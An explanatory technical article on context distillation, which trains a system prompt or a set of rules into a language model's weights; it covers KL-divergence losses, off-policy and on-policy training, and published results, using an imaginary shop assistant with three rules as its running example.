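# Context distillation: training system prompts and written instructions into a model's weights

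## What a prompt does and what it means to train it in

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as though a particular text were in its prompt, even when it isn't. The text may be a company's instructions to its chatbot, a set of example conversations, a statement of values or a task manual. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method under this name in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Some people call it prompt distillation. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses "baking" for its version, which trains a single prompt into a small add-on to the model.

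### How text in front of a question changes the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The models of Askell and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so every step produced 65,536 probabilities adding up to one. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of sixty tokens takes sixty runs.

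Every earlier token can influence the probabilities of the next token, and this is the only way a prompt affects the output. If C is the prompt and X is the text that follows, then P(X) is the probability the model gives X with nothing before it, and P(X|C), "X given C", is the probability it gives X after C. Prompting means choosing a C that makes the wanted X likely.

As an illustration, take an imaginary online shop that runs a chat assistant. Every conversation begins with three rules that the customer does not see:

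1. Answer in at most three sentences.
2. Send any refund above $50 to a human.
3. If a customer reports a hazard, give the emergency number first.

If a customer writes that a new kettle is throwing sparks, a general-purpose model without the rules would probably put most of its probability on an opening such as "I'm sorry to hear that". Adding the rules to the prompt makes the emergency number the likely opening, without changing the model itself.

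The shop's rules form a system prompt, which is text that the operator of a service puts ahead of the user's messages. Anthropic's apps have one at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. A prompt doesn't have to contain instructions. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models given this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

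Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which tells an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) how to do something, such as fill in a PDF form. At startup, the system prompt contains only the name and description of each installed skill. The agent loads the whole file when a task seems to call for it.

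A constitution is a written statement of the values and rules a model is meant to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it should already influence the model when a conversation starts, whatever the prompt contains.

### Why the effect ends with the text

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what it computes. A prompt leaves them unchanged, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues point out in *Learning without training* (2025). If you remove the shop's three rules from the prompt, the model runs exactly the computation it would have run if nobody had written them. A chat service that seems to remember its instructions between conversations inserts the same text at the start of each one.

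A model can perform much worse without its prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) gave a model a description and four examples of each of ten language tasks. It scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. With only the input, it scored 9.0, because nothing in the input indicated which task to perform.

Making a prompt's effect last requires changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model that has already been through its main training. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with a target, calculates which direction to move each weight to bring the two closer, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats.

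A cheaper variant freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of them. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a frozen matrix W, LoRA adds a second term, so that the output becomes

Wx + BAx

where A and B are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at a width of 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than one percent as many. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves at first exactly as it did before. An engineer can unload the adapter and have the original model back. *To be or not to be?*, a paper on adjustable prompts, goes a step further. After distilling a prompt into an adapter, *To be or not to be?* (2023) adjusts the weight of the adapter to make the prompt's influence stronger or weaker.

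### Training on the text itself teaches something else

Askell and colleagues use a list of numbers to show why fine-tuning a model on the prompt, as one would on any other document, goes wrong.

A language model prompted with the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63 assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. If the model is instead fine-tuned on that list and then given an empty prompt, it does not give 64 a high probability. Fine-tuning has taught it that documents tend to look like "1, 2, 3, …, 63", so if anything it should start with 1. In one experiment, the fine-tuned models became very confident at counting once a sequence was under way, but they never learned to begin with 64, however long they were trained.

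Fine-tuning on a prompt C moves the model's distribution P(X) towards the distribution that C came from, while prompting with C gives P(X|C), the distribution over what comes after C. More training on C does not make P(X) match P(X|C).

Training a model on the shop's rule "Send any refund above $50 to a human" makes it more likely to write that sentence, but the training never compares its replies to customers with the replies the shop wants. The shop's rules are also only three lines long, and training hard on so little text can damage the model's other abilities.

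How much better it is to distill a prompt than to fine-tune on its text depends on the text. Askell and colleagues found that their distilled models were better than models fine-tuned on the prompt, but the advantage shrank a good deal once they gave both a short prompt. Their text was a set of conversations, so it already contained samples of the behaviour they wanted. The gap would probably be wider for rules, which describe behaviour without showing it.

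### Teacher and student

Context distillation trains a model to match P(X|C) directly. The teacher is the prompted model, a copy that keeps the text in its prompt and supplies the target probabilities. The student gets the same input without the text, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. After training, the student is the distilled model and runs without the text.

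Context distillation takes its name from distillation, an older technique that trains one model to imitate another with different weights, often a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In the setting that Snell and colleagues describe, teacher and student start with identical weights, and the training relies only on the difference between their inputs, though the two models can also differ in size. *Prompt Distillation*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells model training, gives an example in which the teacher's prompt contains an instruction to label the language of a text with a two-letter code. The student trains on the teacher's labels without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it answers a Japanese sentence with only "ja".

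Askell and colleagues write the quantity that training should make small as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training with weights θ, C is fixed, and X is drawn from a large body of ordinary text. If C is the number list, the original model puts a high probability on 64 right after the list. The model in training therefore has to learn to put a high probability on 64 with nothing before it, which fine-tuning on the list did not teach.

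### Measuring the gap with KL divergence

The D_KL in that formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over every token x. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

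Suppose a customer of the shop wants $80 back, and the assistant's reply has got as far as "I will". To keep the sums short, say only two tokens can follow, "forward" (the request, to a colleague) and "refund". The prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The unprompted model, which has no $50 limit to go by, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging over the prompted model's probabilities gives the forward KL:

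0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.989 − 0.195 ≈ 0.79 nats

Averaging over the unprompted model's probabilities gives the reverse KL:

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.330 + 1.362 ≈ 1.03 nats

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Askell et al. and Bhargava et al. train with the forward KL, while Ye, Dong et al. (2026) use the reverse in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. If training moves the student's probabilities from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.2, the forward KL falls from 0.79 to about 0.04.

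The divergence for a whole reply is the sum or average of the divergences at each token. An average can hide a serious error, because most tokens in the shop's replies would be much the same with or without the rules. The rules matter at only a few places: where the third sentence ends, where the reply commits to a refund, and where an answer about sparks begins. If a sixty-token reply has a divergence of 0.79 at the word "forward" and zero everywhere else, the average is 0.013 nats. That looks like an excellent match, even though the customer has probably received an $80 refund that a human should have reviewed.

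### Whether weights can stand in for a prompt

It is not obvious that any change of weights could do the work of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues prove that one can, in a limited sense. In a transformer, the design behind most present language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network that begins by multiplying the result by a weight matrix W. Let a be the output of the attention part for some token when the prompt is absent, and a_C the output when the prompt is there. Change the matrix by

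ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and multiply the new matrix by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is Wa + W(a_C − a), which is W·a_C. The altered layer without the prompt computes just what the original layer computed with it. The same holds through a stack of layers, with some further terms, and in a ten-layer transformer the authors found agreement to about one part in a million.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to the designs that current models use. In tests on two versions of Google's Gemma 3, the altered models generated the same tokens without the prompt as the originals did with it. One of the prompts asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. However, the plain formula becomes unstable in low-precision arithmetic.

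Because a and a_C differ from token to token, ΔW does too. Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed ΔW for every token they generated, which saves no computation because it requires running the model with the prompt. A practical method needs a single change that works for all tokens. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) obtains one by fitting a fixed patch to the token-by-token patches from a collection of examples. Dherin and colleagues tried the same idea on a one-layer transformer that solves small regression problems. They fitted the patch to between 1 and 100 queries. The patched model's output came closer to the prompted model's as the number of queries grew, including on queries outside the fitted set.

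They conclude that a single fixed update probably cannot represent a prompt exactly. They don't prove that no fixed weights could do it, and ordinary training has more freedom than their formula because it can adjust every layer at once. Still, it is sensible to expect a distilled model to only approximate the prompted one, most closely on inputs that resemble the training inputs.

### Why anyone would train a prompt in

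Context distillation was originally meant to save space in the context window. Askell and colleagues worked with models that could take in 8,192 tokens at a time, and their 4,600-word prompt used more than half of that. Space is far less scarce now. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, accepts a million tokens. But long prompts still cost money and slow replies down. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a 5,000-token system prompt adds four cents each time the model processes it. Snell and colleagues used context distillation to cut the input by a factor of eleven in one experiment. Better models need less instruction, which weakens the case for distilling prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company deleted over 80% of its coding agent's system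 prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

Prompts have drawbacks besides cost. A prompt's influence can fade over a long conversation, and Bhargava and colleagues hoped that instructions trained into the weights would have a steadier effect. Prompts can also leak: Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, works from a copy in a public repository of leaked prompts. Operators who don't want users to read their instructions therefore have a reason to train them into the weights, which leaves no prompt text to copy.

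The shop's decision depends on two questions. The first is how closely the distilled assistant would match the prompted one, on the sparking kettle and the $80 refund as well as on everyday questions about delivery. The second is what the shop would lose if the three rules were no longer in the prompt, where the model can refer to them and an engineer can edit them.

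## Training on the prompted model's answers

The most direct way to distill a prompt is to run the prompted model on a large number of inputs, keep a record of what it produces, and train the student on that record with the prompt taken out. For the online shop, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect customer messages, say 5,000 of them.
2. Put the three rules in front of each message and let the original model reply.
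3. Store each reply and, if possible, the probabilities that the model gave to the candidate tokens at each point in it.
4. Train a copy of the model on the same messages and replies without the rules, adjusting its weights until its probabilities come close to the stored ones.

Researchers call this off-policy training, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever picks the next action. A language model's actions are its tokens. The training is off-policy because the student learns from replies written by a different policy, the prompted model.

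The teacher's input contains the rules, the customer's message and the finished reply, while the student's contains only the message and the reply. A transformer predicts the next token at every position in a single pass, so one pass over each input gives the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every token of the reply. The loss adds up the KL divergence between them at the reply tokens and leaves out the message, so training doesn't push the student to predict what customers write.

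### Scoring text that already exists

The 2021 version had no second step. In the loss that Askell and colleagues used, D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ), the text X came from a large corpus, such as the model's original training data. The prompted model only computed probabilities for each next token of this text, and the student was trained to match them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this into a three-step procedure, closely following an appendix of the 2021 paper. They took half their text from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and formatted the Stack Exchange pages as conversations in which the human asks the question and the assistant gives a top-rated answer. They then put a prompt of example conversations before each text, ran a 52-billion-parameter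 model over it once, and stored the 50 most probable next tokens at each position with their log-probabilities. Finally, they trained models of all sizes on these stored predictions, using 350 million tokens in total and a learning rate one-twentieth of the pretraining rate. They started reinforcement learning from the resulting models.

Storing only 50 probabilities saves a great deal of space. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a full record of 350 million positions would hold about 23 trillion numbers, or 46 terabytes at two bytes each. The top 50 and their indices fit into about 70 gigabytes. To make the stored probabilities add up to one, Bai and colleagues added a 51st class for everything else, so that the loss at each token was

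Σᵢ pᵢ · ln( pᵢ / qᵢ ) + p_rest · ln( p_rest / q_rest )

where i runs over the 50 stored tokens, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The student has to give the remaining 65,486 tokens the right total, but it can divide that total among them as it likes. If the total is small, as it usually is, little depends on this.

Existing text suited Anthropic's prompt because a polite and helpful character affects nearly every conversation, but it would not suit the shop's. The $50 limit never matters in a Stack Exchange answer about Python, so the original model would give almost the same probabilities with the shop's rules as without them. The divergence would be close to zero, and the student would learn nothing about refunds. Later methods use inputs chosen to fit the prompt, and the prompted model writes the replies.

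### What the developer has to choose

Snell and colleagues broke the method down into four parts that a developer must supply:

- The **input distribution** D is the source of raw inputs x. It can be a program that generates strings, a pool of unlabelled data or a language model.
- The **teacher template** turns a raw input into the teacher's prompt, usually by adding instructions, explanations and examples.
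- The **student template** turns the same input into the student's prompt. It can add nothing, or just enough to make clear what the request is.
- The **answer extractor** f cuts the teacher's output down to the part that the student should produce.

Together they give the quantity to minimise:

L(θ) = − E_x E_y [ ln P_θ( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ]

E_x is an average over inputs x from D, and E_y is an average over the teacher's outputs y, given the teacher's prompt for x. The goal is to maximize the probability that the student assigns to the extracted answer, given only its own shorter prompt.

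The extractor can remove the teacher's reasoning from the training data, so the teacher can reason at length while the student learns to answer directly. In one experiment, the teacher added eight-digit numbers step by step, and the student trained on the sum alone. The shop's teacher might write "80 is more than 50, so rule 2 applies" before its reply, and the extractor would keep just the reply. If the extractor keeps everything, the student learns to write the reasoning too.

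The student template is useful when one model has to learn several prompts. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each company policy in the student's prompt with a short identifier. They expect a separate system to pick the right identifier for each customer request. The identifier takes a few tokens and gives the student something to associate the rules with.

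Bhargava and colleagues used an empty student template and no extractor. Their loss for baking a prompt u is

L = (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ D_KL( P_θ( yₜ | y₍<t₎, u, x₀ ) ‖ P_θᵤ( yₜ | y₍<t₎, x₀ ) )

where θ stands for the original weights and θᵤ for the baked ones. An exact divergence between the two models would need a sum over every reply they could possibly write. Instead the prompted model writes N replies, and the loss adds up the divergence token by token along each. The x₀ in the formula is a question placed between the prompt and the reply. Bhargava and colleagues took these questions from an existing question-answering dataset, and found that they made training converge faster to weights that worked on new inputs. They baked several different instructions with questions from the same dataset, SQuAD, without writing any to suit the instruction.

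### Sampled answers or stored probabilities

The formula of Snell and colleagues trains on sampled answers alone, and the loss in Prompt Baking uses the probabilities behind them. In principle both lead to the same place. If the teacher's distribution at some token is p and the student's is q, the average loss from training on tokens sampled from p is

H(p) + D_KL( p ‖ q )

where H(p), the entropy of the teacher's distribution, does not depend on the student. With unlimited samples, the student that minimises one loss also minimises the other.

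With few samples, training on sampled replies is much noisier than training on stored probabilities. For the customer who wants $80 back, the prompted model continues "I will" with "forward" nine times in ten and "refund" once. A sampled reply contains one of the two words, and training treats that word as the only correct one, so one reply in ten pushes the student towards refunding the money. It takes about 36 samples to estimate the 0.9 to within a standard error of five percentage points, while a single row of stored probabilities contains it exactly. The student also learns from similar messages, so it doesn't need 36 samples of each one, but it still has to average out a lot of noise. Snell and colleagues avoided training on single sampled answers because of this noise. They approximated the teacher's distribution with 100 sampled tokens at each position, which took far less memory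 than the full distribution.

Bhargava and colleagues tested how many of the teacher's token probabilities the student needs. Using an instruction to reverse the input, they trained the student on only the teacher's most probable tokens and varied how many they kept. Keeping one amounts to ordinary training on the answer. For a dataset of a given size, the student failed to generalise when they kept fewer tokens than some threshold. They suspect that this threshold falls as the dataset grows, so that extra examples could partly replace stored probabilities, and vice versa.

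Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, ran the most careful comparison. They distilled facts from documents rather than instructions, but the training method is the same. They generated 30 training questions for each test question and trained Llama-3-8B either on sampled answers or on the probabilities the same model produced with the document in its prompt. Training on probabilities gave 86.1% correct answers on questions about Amazon reviews, against 75.9% for sampled answers, and 94.4% against 89.5% on Wikipedia passages. Training on answers needed about ten times as many questions to match the model distilled with 20 questions per test question. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), a later study on Qwen3-8B, also found that distilling probabilities worked better.

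Storing the teacher's probabilities also makes errors in the training answers less harmful. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so some answers contained errors. This did no harm, because the loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each step, including after a mistake, rather than to reproduce the answer. When they trained directly on answers sampled this way, accuracy fell, including from 69.8% to 64.1% on Reddit posts.

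They also tried a much larger teacher, with 70 billion parameters. It gave worse results than the 8-billion-parameter model teaching itself on three of the four datasets. They attribute this to the student spending its training on copying the bigger model's style. Using the same network as teacher and student also saves memory. With an adapter, the engineer needs only one copy of the weights, and switches the adapter off to get the teacher's probabilities and on to get the student's.

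Recent projects differ in how many of the prompted model's token probabilities they store. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) kept those of the top 100 tokens at each position, while *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which covers millions of documents, kept 16. Training on answers alone also remains common, partly because many commercial models return text without probabilities. The language-labelling recipe from Thinking Machines uses this approach.

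Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* uses a 70-line prompt of rules for labelling the language of a text. With this prompt, the teacher labels twelve sentences, each in a different language. It gets ten right, but calls the Turkish sentence English and the Urdu one Arabic. An adapter trained on those twelve labels for ten steps then labels twelve new sentences without the prompt. It also gets ten right and makes the same two mistakes.

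Sampled answers are good enough here because each one is a single label with little uncertainty, so training on probabilities would add little. But the prompt also has rules for code, web addresses and text that contains no letters, while all twelve training sentences and all twelve test sentences were plain prose. The result therefore shows that the student learned the answer format and the teacher's habits on plain prose, but not whether it learned anything else in the prompt's 70 lines. Thinking Machines' full recipe uses 2,100 sentences.

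### Why the inputs decide which rules the student learns

The shop has a more serious version of the same problem. Its first rule, which limits replies to three sentences, affects almost every reply, so 5,000 customer messages provide thousands of demonstrations. If one message in 1,000 mentions a hazard, the same 5,000 messages demonstrate the third rule about five times on average. By chance, about one such collection in eight would have two or fewer messages that mention a hazard. If hazards came up once in 5,000 messages, more than a third of collections would have none.

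Five examples also contribute very little to the loss. With sixty-token replies, the student trains on 300,000 tokens, and the hazard rule changes only the openings of five replies. Even if the student learns all five examples, it may not apply the rule to a hazard they don't cover, such as a hot plug when the examples covered sparks, smoke and a swollen battery.

Collecting 500 hazard reports would take half a million messages, so it is easier to write 500 of them and add them to the training set. The added reports don't teach the student that hazards are common, because the loss covers only the reply given the message. The student is trained to match the prompted model's reply to a hazard report, however often such reports occur.

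The training set should also include messages that resemble those that trigger a rule but don't trigger it, so that only the actual rule explains the teacher's replies. If every training message that contains the word "smoke" is an emergency, the student may give the emergency number to a customer who wants a kettle in smoke grey. For a rule with a refund limit, the set should include requests on both sides of the limit, such as $45 and $55.

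A student can learn to ignore its instructions if the input alone reveals the task. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform four classification tasks according to a number in its prompt. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The model scored 68% with the right number. With the wrong one, it still scored 61% on the task that usually went with the input, so it was mostly ignoring the number and going by the type of text. Another version used the same instructions but paired every number with inputs from all four tasks. Accuracy with the right number was about the same, at 70%, but with the wrong number it dropped to 16%, as it should when a model follows the number.

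When a prompt applies to every reply, the choice of training questions matters less, which is probably why Bhargava and colleagues could train a model to be "always sad" with general knowledge questions. For narrower prompts, researchers pick a dataset within the prompt's scope. Ye and colleagues distilled a medical system prompt with multiple-choice medical questions, and a safety prompt with social media posts and other statements that the model had to judge as acceptable or not.

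Inputs outside the prompt's scope also help keep the training from damaging other abilities. Kujanpää and colleagues filled half of every batch with general instructions and trained the student to answer those as the original model did with no document in its prompt. On six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, the original model averaged 38.3%. The student averaged 34.0% after distillation alone and 37.2% with the mixed batches. The shop could not copy this method directly, because its three-sentence rule also applies to general questions, and a teacher without the rules in its prompt would train the student to break it. The teacher would have to keep the rules in its prompt for those inputs too, as Askell and colleagues did with ordinary text.

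### Generating inputs from the prompt itself

Writing messages by hand works for three rules. For a long list, the rules themselves can be used to generate the inputs, and Asawa and colleagues built a method that does this. In one of their tests, which resembles the shop example, a model has to calculate the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, such as 5% off electronics for veterans. They scored a model on 256 carts and counted an answer as correct only if it was within a cent of the right price.

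Asawa and colleagues started with three example questions and the list of rules. A language model split the list into separate rules. A second model picked a few that could apply together, and the first model then wrote a cart to which they would apply, in the format of the three examples. The second model was a base model, which is trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. They chose it because instruction-trained models kept picking nearly the same rules each time, which would have left most of the list without examples. Finally, a model decided which of the 30 rules applied to the new cart, since the cart might trigger rules that nobody intended.

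When they distilled the full list using only the three example questions, Qwen3-8B got 3% of the carts right without the rules in its prompt. With 8,000 generated carts, it got 30%. This is the clearest measurement available of how training inputs affect the distillation of a long list of rules, because the list and the model were the same in both runs. Even 30% is low, although the task also requires several steps of exact arithmetic.

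Asawa and colleagues then brought the score to 36% by giving the teacher only the rules that applied to each cart, instead of all 30. The teacher made fewer mistakes, so the student had better answers to learn from. Filtering the rules mattered more than having realistic questions. Training on 4,096 carts from the program that also produced the test carts, with all 30 rules in the teacher's prompt, gave 27%, while training on the same number of generated carts with filtered rules gave 34%.

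With filtering, though, the teacher is no longer the model with the full text in its prompt, and the student can end up better than that model, as it did on the discount task. This is an improvement for an operator who wants the rules followed, but not for one who has tested a prompted assistant and wants the same behavior without the prompt. The filter can also make mistakes. If it drops the hazard rule for a message about a hot plug, the teacher replies without the rule, and the student learns to do the same.

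Generated inputs don't help a model that can't follow the prompt in the first place. Llama 3.1 8B got under 5% of the carts right with all the rules in its prompt, and about 3% after distillation. Liu and colleagues generated artificial company policies of adjustable difficulty and found the same weakness in stronger models when rules had nested conditions. With the policy in its prompt, Qwen3-32B completed 83% of requests in the easiest setting and 11% in the hardest, which had more tasks and conditions nested three levels deep.

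Because the teacher was so unreliable, they trained on correct solutions from their policy generator, with reasoning steps added by hand. The training sets had between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. This method goes beyond context distillation but had a similar coverage problem. A rule with three nested yes-or-no conditions can have eight outcomes, and the examples have to cover all of them. On Qwen2.5-32B, performance fell by up to 46% as the nesting increased from one level to three.

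To fix this, they sorted the rules by type and produced different material for each. A language model labelled each rule as a fact, a behaviour, a simple condition or a complex condition. Every rule got paraphrases and question-answer pairs. Behaviours also got demonstrations, and complex conditions also got simulated situations whose outcome depends on the condition. Adding this material to the solved examples improved results by up to 41% when examples were scarce and up to 22% when the policies were complex. The simulated situations were crucial for the complex policies. The shop's hazard rule is a simple condition under this scheme, but "send refunds above $50 to a human, unless the item is faulty and less than a month old" would be a complex one, and it would need messages for every combination of its conditions.

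### How many different inputs

Asawa and colleagues also tested whether it is better to generate more carts or more answers to each cart. With about 4,000 answers in total, one answer to each of 4,096 carts gave 34%, and eight answers to each of 512 carts gave 30%. With about 8,000 answers, one answer to each of 8,192 carts gave 36%, and eight answers to each of 1,024 carts gave 38%. New inputs seem to matter most until the rules have enough examples, after which repeated answers to the same inputs do at least as well. These gaps are between five and ten of the 256 test carts, so the exact point where the advantage shifts is uncertain.

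Experiments on mathematical reasoning found even less need for variety. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained student models on 64,000 worked solutions from another model, in sets ranging from 500 problems with 128 solutions each to 16,000 problems with four each. The number of problems hardly affected accuracy across four base models and five mathematics tests.

The two findings are probably compatible, because the student has to learn something different in each kind of training. Every maths solution demonstrates the same step-by-step way of working, so 500 problems demonstrate it as well as 16,000 do. Similarly, every reply demonstrates the shop's three-sentence rule. But 128 replies to a question about delivery times contain no information about sparks, so they don't teach the hazard rule.

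Recent systems therefore try to make generated inputs varied and relevant to the text. The pipeline behind *Doc-to-LoRA* asks a model for five questions about a document, then shows it those questions and asks for five harder ones that don't overlap with them. It discards the answers that come with the questions and has the target model write new ones. *Ask to Distill* (2026) also trains the question writer, rewarding it according to how much useful supervision each question brings out from a particular teacher for a particular student. The method uses replies that the student writes, but the idea also applies to stored replies. The shop could run the original model on each candidate message with and without the rules, measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and favour the messages where they differ most. A message about a sparking kettle would score high, while one about delivery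 times would score near zero.

Even with better messages, the student trains almost entirely on situations that the prompted model gets into, because the prompted model wrote every stored reply. Once deployed, the student writes its own replies and can get into other situations. Suppose it starts its answer about the kettle with "I'm sorry to hear that", as the original model would have. The prompted model rarely begins that way when a customer reports sparks, so the training data contains few or no examples of how to get from there to the emergency number. Sampling the prompted model's answers at a high temperature adds some unusual openings at random, but the student may make different mistakes.

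## Training on the unprompted model's own answers

The student has to make mistakes during training to learn how to recover from them, so on-policy training has the student write the replies. The student answers a customer without the rules in its prompt, the teacher computes probabilities for that answer with the rules in its prompt, and the loss compares the two models' probabilities at every token.

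If the student opens its reply about the kettle with "I'm sorry to hear that", the teacher can still compute probabilities for what comes next. The teacher has the hazard rule in its prompt, so it is likely to put most of the probability on the emergency number, and the student learns to give the number at that point.

If the student isn't trained on its own answers, small departures add up. With a 1% chance at each token of departing from what the prompted model would write, about 45% of its 60-token replies will contain at least one departure. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) explain this problem using a 2011 result on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues. A learner that only copies an expert drifts away from the situations the expert demonstrated, and its errors accumulate.

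### One training step

Ye and colleagues call their version On-Policy Context Distillation. Each training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of inputs, 128 in their system-prompt experiments.
2. Let the student write a complete reply y to each input x, without the prompt C.
3. Give the teacher the prompt, the input and the student's reply, and compute its probabilities at every position of the reply. The teacher doesn't write anything.
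4. Compute the reverse KL at each position, average it over the reply, and adjust the student's weights to make it smaller.

The loss is

L(θ) = E_x E_y [ (1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL( P_θ( · | x, y₍<t₎ ) ‖ P_T( · | C, x, y₍<t₎ ) ) ]

where P_θ is the student, P_T is the teacher, |y| is the length of the reply, and E_y is an average over replies that the student writes. Bhargava and colleagues' loss for prompt baking averages over the teacher's replies instead, and its KL divergence runs the other way.

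Ye and colleagues trained on the system prompts for 50 steps, or 6,400 replies. An engineer can't generate these replies in advance, because the student changes at every step and its old replies soon stop being typical of it. The teacher also has to return probabilities for text that another model wrote, so on-policy training is mostly limited to people who can run the teacher themselves.

The exact divergence at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Ye and colleagues sum over only the student's 256 most probable tokens. This is a reasonable shortcut for the reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability, so tokens that are very unlikely under the student contribute almost nothing. However, the sum leaves out any token outside the student's 256, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues,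 2026) instead keeps the teacher's most probable tokens and groups the rest into one extra class, much as Bai and colleagues did with stored probabilities.

### What the direction of the divergence does

Suppose the reply to the customer who wants $80 back has reached "I will", and three words can follow. "Forward" and "pass" both send the request to a colleague, and the prompted model gives each a probability of 0.495. "Refund" gets the remaining 0.01. One imperfect student gives each word a probability of 1/3, and another gives "forward" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each.

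| | Even student (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Concentrated student (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The forward KL is lower for the even student, even though that student gives a refund a third of the time. Most of the concentrated student's penalty comes from "pass", which the teacher uses half the time and the student almost never uses (0.495 · ln(0.495/0.01) ≈ 1.93). The reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student. The even student's penalty comes from "refund", which the teacher almost never uses (⅓ · ln(0.333/0.01) ≈ 1.17).

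Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), people who distill text generators generally prefer the reverse KL because it discourages the student from writing text the teacher assigns low probability. The shop would prefer it too, since it doesn't care whether the assistant says "forward" or "pass". A company that prompted a model to write varied advertising slogans might not, because the concentrated student loses nearly all of the variety. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences can reach zero and the direction doesn't matter, so the choice should matter more for small students than for students that start as copies of the teacher.

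The reverse KL also gives a weak training signal for rules that ask for something the model would hardly ever do unprompted. Let q be the student's probability for a token, p the teacher's, and D the reverse KL at that position. A training step raises the token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to p − q under the forward KL and to q · (D + ln(p/q)) under the reverse KL. Suppose the unprompted model opens with the emergency number one time in a thousand, the prompted model does so nine times in ten, and only one other opening is possible. The increase is then proportional to 0.899 under the forward KL and 0.009 under the reverse KL, about a hundred times less. Training software usually rescales its steps, so the practical gap is probably smaller. But the student also gets almost no practice at continuing from the number, because it almost never opens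 with it.

This may be part of why practice is less settled than theory. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from the reverse KL, but report that the forward KL gave the best results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two, and reports more stable training. In the refund example, this divergence, like the forward KL, is lower for the even student (0.11) than for the concentrated one (0.19).

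### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues distilled two automatically optimised system prompts. The medical prompt tells the model to analyse the options carefully, explain its reasoning and prioritise accuracy, but contains no medical facts. The safety prompt gives five guidelines for judging statements, such as separating opinion from fact and recognising sarcasm, and specifies the answer format. The teacher was a frozen model of the same size as the student. The off-policy method in the comparison used the teacher's replies and the forward KL. The scores are percentages of correct answers on about 500 test questions per task.

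| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

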